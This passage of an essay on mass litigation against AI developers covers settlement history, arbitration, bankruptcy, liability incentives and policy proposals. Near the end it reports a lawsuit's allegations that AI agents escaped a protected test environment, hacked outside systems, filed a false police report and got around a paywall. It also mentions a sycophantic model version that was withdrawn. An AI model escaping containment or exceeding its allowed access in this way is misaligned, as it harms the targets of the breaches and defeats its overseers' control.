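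In a letter to claimants, the Vioxx Claims Administrator (2009) described three "gates" that each claim had to pass. Claimants had to show that they had a heart attack or stroke documented in medical records from the time, received at least 30 pills within 60 days, and used the drug close to the event. A committee of lawyers from both sides could admit claims that narrowly failed, and it admitted more than 8,100. Claimants who were still refused could appeal to a court-appointed special master or go back to suing Merck. Enrollment reached 51,036 people, more than 99.5% of those eligible.

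According to the Sun Journal, points depended on the severity of the injury, how long the person had taken Vioxx, and the person's age and other heart risks, and the minimum payment was $5,000. New England Biz Law Update's *Merck agrees to $4.85B Vioxx settlement* (2007) estimated the average payment at about $100,000 before fees. The MDL judge later capped lawyers' fees at 32% and awarded 6.5% of the settlement, about $315 million, for work that had benefited all the plaintiffs.

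A chatbot settlement could rely on account logs as proof of use, as drug settlements rely on pharmacy records. Injury would be harder to document than a heart attack diagnosed in a hospital, especially for people who say a chatbot deepened a delusion they never saw a doctor about.

### The 3M earplugs

Veterans alleged that 3M's military earplugs had failed to protect their hearing, and their MDL grew to 391,225 cases. The parties held sixteen bellwether trials before settling in August 2023, according to Levin Papantonio, a plaintiffs' firm. Plaintiffs won ten, with awards from under $2 million to $77.5 million.

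In the *Combat Arms Settlement Agreement* (2023), 3M agreed to pay up to $6 billion by 2029, but it could withdraw if fewer than 98% of claimants took part. Up to $1.2 billion of the money depended on participation above 98% (Insurance Journal, 2023), which gave the plaintiffs' lawyers good reason to pursue the last holdouts. To join, a claimant had to sign a release and agree to the permanent dismissal of the case.

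In March 2024 3M announced more than 99% participation in its earplug settlement. 3M's *Combat Arms Earplugs Settlement Moves to Final Resolution* (2024) gives a total of 293,000 claims, of which 249,000, or 85%, had registered. Excluding the 41,000 claims that courts had dismissed raises the figure to almost 99%. Divided among the registered claimants, the $6 billion settlement comes to about $24,000 each before fees. Juries had awarded far more to the plaintiffs who won bellwether trials, but 3M was appealing, and most claimants had never had to prove their hearing loss to a jury.

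### Settlements one case at a time

No chatbot developer has yet announced a global settlement of injury claims. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four other families' suits from Colorado, New York and Texas. The families had sued Google because it had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. The settlement terms were not disclosed, so other families could not use the amounts as a starting point for their own negotiations.

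Social media companies have also settled individual cases just before trial. Meta settled on 30 October 2026, during jury selection in Los Angeles, and Snap followed on 2 November. These settlements remove the risk of another public verdict, but they leave everyone else with less information about what the remaining claims are worth, which can delay a global settlement.

The $27 million that the four companies reportedly paid Breathitt County's school district is a poor guide to what other districts will receive. Breathitt had claimed only about $3 million in past losses, and the companies were probably paying extra to avoid the first school district trial. Later districts may not get that premium, so the $35 billion total in The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* (2026), which multiplies Breathitt's settlement by 1,300 districts, may be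 too high.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's August 2026 settlement pays governments rather than injured users. It ended a trial that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had begun in Oakland eight days earlier. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved it on 26 August, the day the states announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak, according to the Free Speech Center. New Mexico had already won $942 million from Meta in its own case, an outcome Meta disputes.

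Published totals for what Meta could pay range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. Meta owes a little over $12 billion whatever its rivals do. It owes roughly $5 billion more only if they accept similar restrictions and pay comparable sums. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) compares the official figures. The District of Columbia's attorney general gave a guaranteed $12.1 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion, Connecticut's gave $12.19 billion guaranteed, and Meta gave $12.7 billion out of $18 billion. The statements don't explain the differences. Connecticut's statement includes Snap among the rivals, while Meta's mentions only TikTok and YouTube.

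Rivals can meet the condition by settling, becoming subject to equivalent laws or complying voluntarily under verification. A popular new app could undo it, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

For users under 18, the California attorney general's statement lists changes including these:

- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
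- no notifications by default overnight or during school hours
- no counts of likes and no cosmetic surgery filters
- an option to have a feed that isn't personalized
- better age checks and an independent auditor

If the rivals join, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Some of these changes go further than the private plaintiffs could have demanded. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that they could not base claims on the absence of default time limits or nighttime blocks, yet Meta agreed to add both. The settlement doesn't change infinite scroll, though, and the auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta. Meta's obligations also expire after ten years (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

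Private injury claims and those of school districts and cities remain open. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* (2026) quotes the exclusion of "any claims of private individuals" and notes that the deal creates no fund for families. The firm represents such families, so it has an interest in stressing these limits. A settlement between OpenAI and the states now suing it could likewise leave the plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 to pursue their own cases.

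### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

A developer can also try to keep claims out of court. Many companies' terms of use require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and to give up class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrides a state rule against such waivers. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 contained both provisions and gave new users 30 days to opt out of arbitration. An arbitrator hears the case without a jury, usually in private, and a win for one user doesn't bind the company in the next case.

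Arbitration clauses are hard to enforce in many of the current lawsuits because the user who accepted the terms was a minor. California lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Companies answer that a teenager can't keep the benefits of a service while rejecting one of its terms, and some courts have agreed. One mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration over terms her son had accepted at 15.

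Relatives may never have agreed to arbitrate. In California, a wrongful death claim belongs to the surviving family, and an arbitration clause that the dead person accepted generally doesn't bind them outside medical malpractice cases. The clause may still bind the estate, which brings the dead person's own claims. A shooting victim, or a child whose photograph someone else uploaded to Grok, usually hasn't accepted any terms relevant to the dispute.

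Arbitration can also become expensive for the company, which normally pays most of the fees for each case. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands over its Echo devices. OpenAI's 2024 terms addressed this problem by grouping similar demands into batches of up to 50. However, a court may reject such rules. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a mass arbitration system partly because early rulings could control the cases of people who had no chance to take part.

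Arbitration fees put the most pressure on a company when thousands of people have small claims. In a few dozen cases over deaths and psychosis, the fees would hardly matter, and a developer would gain more from avoiding juries and publicity.

### Bankruptcy

A bankruptcy filing stops nearly all lawsuits against the company at once. The company can then propose a plan that pays injury claims from a trust. If enough creditors vote for the plan and a judge approves it, it can bind those who objected, which an ordinary global settlement cannot do.

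Owners and business partners have tried to get the same protection without going bankrupt themselves. The Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, offered up to $6 billion toward Purdue's plan in return for an end to opioid suits against the family, even by people who had not agreed to the deal. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not allow this. So if an AI developer went bankrupt, its plan generally couldn't protect its founders, investors or a partner such as Google against claimants who refused to release them.

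Johnson & Johnson, though rich, tried to resolve its talc cases in bankruptcy by moving them into a new subsidiary. Courts dismissed the subsidiary's first filing in January 2023 and its second in July because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. In March 2025 a Texas judge rejected a third attempt, worth about $9 billion, because the claimants' vote was flawed and the releases were too broad. The cases returned to the ordinary courts, and the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation still counted 68,914 in the talc MDL in August 2026.

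3M also failed to resolve its earplug litigation through bankruptcy. Its subsidiary Aearo, the original maker of the earplugs, filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2023. 3M signed the settlement less than three months later. A large, solvent AI developer would probably meet the same resistance. Bankruptcy is more realistic for a developer that cannot pay the claims against it.

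### Who gains from these settlements

Elizabeth Burch, a law professor at the University of Georgia, argues in *Mass Tort Deals* (2019) that lead lawyers and defendants bargain mostly with each other. The defendant wants to end as many claims as possible, the lawyers want their fees, and the claimants have little say. She cites the settlement program for the heartburn drug Propulsid, in which 37 of 6,012 claimants received money, about $6.5 million in total, while the lead lawyers got roughly $27 million.

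She also criticizes settlement terms that push clients to accept. The original Vioxx agreement required participating lawyers to recommend the deal to every eligible client and, as far as ethics rules allowed, to stop representing those who refused. After objections, the parties clarified that lawyers should still use their own judgment. High participation under such terms is poor evidence that claimants liked the deal, because anyone who refuses may have to find another lawyer for an expensive case against a large company.

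The invented grid shows another drawback. A defendant pays to end the litigation, so it wants the settlement to cover doubtful claims too. If the total is fixed, paying those claims leaves less for people with serious injuries and good proof. Strict eligibility rules help, but they also exclude genuine victims whose records are lost.

Defenders of these settlements reply that most claimants would otherwise get no hearing. If a hundred courts each held four earplug trials a year, 3M's 249,000 registered claimants would need more than 600 years. Merck had won two thirds of its Vioxx trials, so many people who accepted its money might have lost in court. Andrew Bradt and Theodore Rave, in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019), add that lawyers who repeatedly lead MDLs can credibly promise a defendant an end to the litigation, and can charge the defendant more for it.

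Those arguments justify settling, but not every settlement term. Burch wants judges to make lawyers compete for leadership roles, tie their fees to what claimants receive, and return more cases to their original courts for trial when settlement talks fail. These changes would leave claimants free to settle and give them a better alternative if the offer is poor.

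## What mass litigation gives AI developers reason to do

Besides compensating people, tort law is supposed to make companies more careful. The standard economic model of product liability, which FindLaw sets out, assumes that each extra dollar a company spends on safety reduces the risk of injury by less than the previous dollar did. More spending is worthwhile for society until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. A developer that expects to pay the full cost of every injury has reason to spend up to that point, while one that expects to pay less will stop sooner.

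### How much of the harm a developer expects to pay for

The payment a developer should expect for each injury is

q × s × D ÷ (1 + r)^t

where q is the share of injured people who claim, s is the chance that a claimant gets paid, D is the average payment, r is the developer's yearly discount rate and t is the number of years before it pays. Dividing by (1 + r)^t reflects the fact that money due in five years costs a company less than money due today.

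Suppose each injury does $3 million of harm, the discount rate is 10% and payment takes five years. All the figures here are invented:

| | Separate suits | Grouped claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who claim (q) | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of payment (s) | 50% | 60% |
| Average payment (D) | $3 million | $1 million |
| Expected payment per injury | about $47,000 | about $149,000 |

Each successful claimant gets less in the grouped cases, but many more people file claims because their lawyers share the cost of the evidence. Grouping roughly triples the developer's incentive to prevent injuries, but still leaves it at about 5% of the harm. A safeguard that prevented 20 such injuries would be worth $60 million to society and save the developer about $3 million.

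A claim rate of 5% may not be far off for people suing alone. OpenAI's estimate implied that roughly 560,000 of its weekly users at the time showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT had seriously harmed one in a thousand of them, which is only a guess, 560 people would have had a claim. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted just over 20 suits against OpenAI in June 2026, and some of those concerned other injuries. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, attribute the gap between injuries and claims to the cost of proof, since tracing a loss to an opaque AI system takes experts and documents that few individuals can afford. They write about bad legal advice from AI, but people trying to prove that a chatbot caused a delusion face the same problem.

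The formula leaves out several costs. Punitive damages doubled K.G.M.'s award against Meta and YouTube. Developers pay their own lawyers even when they win, although grouping claims lowers the legal cost of each one. Bad publicity can drive away users and staff. A court order or settlement can require design changes, as Meta's settlement with the states did. A company may lose more from reduced use of its product than it pays in damages.

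A developer's incentive to make its product safer depends on how much it would save by being more careful, so a large payout doesn't necessarily improve safety. For example, a global settlement might pay everyone who used a model heavily and later fell ill, including people who would have fallen ill anyway. The developer would pay more, but better safeguards would hardly have reduced the amount.

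### Delay and the short life of a model

In the example, a five-year wait cuts the value of the payment by 38%. California law can offset some of this loss, because a defendant who rejects a plaintiff's formal settlement offer in an injury case and then does worse at trial owes 10% yearly interest from the date of the offer. But a startup that may not survive until its next funding round could discount future payments much more steeply. At a discount rate of 40% a year, the grouped payment is worth about $45,000, slightly less than the figure for separate suits.

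AI models also change faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after Judge Murphy ruled that the cases about it should be coordinated. The social media litigation took more than three years to reach a verdict. On that schedule, a jury would consider GPT-4o long after OpenAI had replaced it, and an order to redesign it would come too late.

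A verdict could still influence later models, because a developer can reuse features such as stored memories in a new model. But the managers who approved the design may have left before the verdict.

### Insurance and insolvency

Liability insurance weakens the incentive if the premium doesn't depend on the developer's behavior, but strengthens it if the insurer charges more for risky models, requires tests or leaves the developer to pay the first part of each claim. The developer then bears some of the cost years before any verdict. Amir and colleagues propose premiums tied to measured performance.

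That requires insurers willing to cover the risk, and some are becoming reluctant. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A rich developer without insurance bears its own losses and so has more reason to be careful, but the victims of a small uninsured developer may get nothing.

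Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the American public, that its insurance might not provide enough cover for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of its copyright settlement with authors, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

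A company also has little financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it gains nothing financially by spending more than that on prevention.

The largest developers have enough assets to pay ordinary injury claims. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than 20 times what 3M agreed to pay over its earplugs, although Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Limited assets matter mainly for small developers and for extreme events.

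### Discovery and written safety tests

AI developers routinely "red-team" their models, trying to provoke harmful output so they can fix the cause. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley asked in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) whether the behavior these tests uncover could make a developer liable, and found many legal obstacles. They oppose both general immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific investments in safety.

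Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, can make this testing useful to a developer's defense. In a negligence case, a developer that looked for delusional conversations, found a fault and fixed it can show the jury that it took care. But a report of a fault that the developer did not fix is among the best exhibits a plaintiff can have and may support punitive damages. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to test less or write less down.

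Something like this may have happened at Meta. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after a leak of internal studies, company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. A legal duty to keep and publish safety records would counteract the temptation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it mostly doesn't cover suicides and delusions.

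In California, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage companies from making improvements. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 might point to OpenAI's newer safeguards as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

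### What developers did after families sued

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, two months after the *Garcia* suit. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats, and it enforced the ban from late November. OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to move likely minors to a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

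The lawsuits probably contributed, but the companies faced other pressures in the same months. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and parents testified in the Senate a few days later. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained, months before the Raines sued.

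Comparing companies that families have sued with those they haven't would not settle the matter either, because if liability works as intended, a suit against one developer will also lead its competitors to change their products. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, and either the suits against other companies or the bad press about its own chatbots could explain the decision.

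Anthropic's risk disclosures are even weaker evidence. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the company's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Investors can sue over important omissions from a filing, so a company has good reason to list every danger it can think of, whatever it expects from injury suits. The filing does describe one real tradeoff, which is that Anthropic may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, even though this could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

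### Whether liability is worth its cost

The legal economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that product liability often does more harm than good. They point out that for each dollar victims receive through the courts, legal expenses average more than a dollar. They found little evidence that liability had made products much safer. Companies already lose sales when they hurt customers, regulators set safety rules, and health insurance pays many victims' bills.

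Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this evidence falls far short of proving the article's claim and that the article ignores other benefits of tort law. They are known for arguing that tort law exists to let injured people hold wrongdoers to account. That benefit is real, but mass litigation is poor at providing it, because most claimants in a global settlement never have their case heard and the company usually admits no wrongdoing.

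The argument against liability is also much weaker for chatbots than for cars or medicines. Polinsky and Shavell apply it particularly to widely sold products for which market forces and regulation work fairly well, and they accept that liability may be desirable where those are weak. ChatGPT is widely used, but its users can't easily judge how likely a long conversation is to worsen a delusion, and no federal agency approves chatbots before release. By the economists' reasoning, liability for chatbots may be worth its cost, at least until regulation improves.

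Lawsuits may also discourage useful inventions. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find new products harder to assess than old ones, so a bias against unfamiliar risks could keep products that are safer overall off the market. A chatbot developer might respond to the suicide cases by making its model refuse to discuss suicide, which would protect the company but fail users who had nobody else to talk to.

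### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Ordinary damages cover only the harm that happened, even if the same conduct could easily have caused much worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages for the part of the risk that nobody could insure or pay for. Courts would award them in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, and would not require proof of malice. The developer would then pay for extreme risks before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money.

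Suppose an AI agent causes $2 million of damage to a hospital's computers, and releasing the agent carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster is $10 million. If the release is likely to produce only this claim, the court would add $10 million to the hospital's $2 million.

Nobody can measure such a small probability reliably. If an expert persuades the jury that the chance was 1 in 10,000, the addition becomes $100 million, or 50 times the hospital's loss. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Courts may consider harm that could have happened, but the Court meant potential harm to the plaintiff.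 Almost all the victims of Weil's hypothetical disaster would be outside the lawsuit. I think this is a more serious obstacle than the arithmetic, because a state legislature can't remove it.

### Certified private oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license competing private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary. In exchange, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of its models, though consumer protection and civil rights law would still apply.

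This would address delay better than lawsuits do, because certifiers could act before anyone was hurt. Ball also wants oversight to apply to companies instead of individual models, so it would continue after a company retired a model like GPT-4o.

The main objection is that certifiers may compete for developers' business by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but victims would lose their claims before anyone knew whether the safeguards worked.

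The protection's reach also depends on what counts as misuse. The family of the Florida State University victim would probably lose its claim if OpenAI were certified, since the shooter was the user. The Raines' case is less clear because they blame the product's design, while OpenAI has argued in court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death. If a judge accepted that argument under Ball's system, the protection could cover many of the cases in JCCP 5431.

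### Harms that produce no mass of claimants

Courts know how to group the claims from a single catastrophe, as federal judges did after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. BP could afford to pay tens of billions of dollars for that spill, but few AI developers could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter them too little.

Other harms are spread too thinly for individuals to prove in court. Anthropic warns in its filing that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that erode trust, Nolan reported. No individual can show a court how much of that harm they suffered or which company caused it. The states' suits against OpenAI can address somewhat more of the harm because a state doesn't have to prove each resident's injury, but it must still show a specific violation of the law.

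Near misses often leave nobody with a claim worth bringing. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a company could not sue for trespass over unwanted emails that did not damage its computers or impair how they worked. Under that rule, even if an AI agent's break-in is alarming, its developer may owe no damages if the agent leaves the system intact.

Four nonprofit groups took a different approach on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court and asked for an order barring them from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later.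 It also describes agents that entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall on Georgia's vote data.

The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which allows private plaintiffs to seek court orders but not damages. They must still show that they were injured themselves, and they claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This is a plausible basis for suing, because the California Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can sue under this law if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

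The order the plaintiffs want will be much harder to get. California judges can decline to decide unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and freezing AI development at five companies comes close to that. The companies can also object that not every incident involves all of them. A judge persuaded by the claims about the agents could order something narrower, such as independent checks on the closed environments where developers test them. Such an order could prevent an injury instead of awarding damages afterwards, but the court would have to keep revising it as the models changed.
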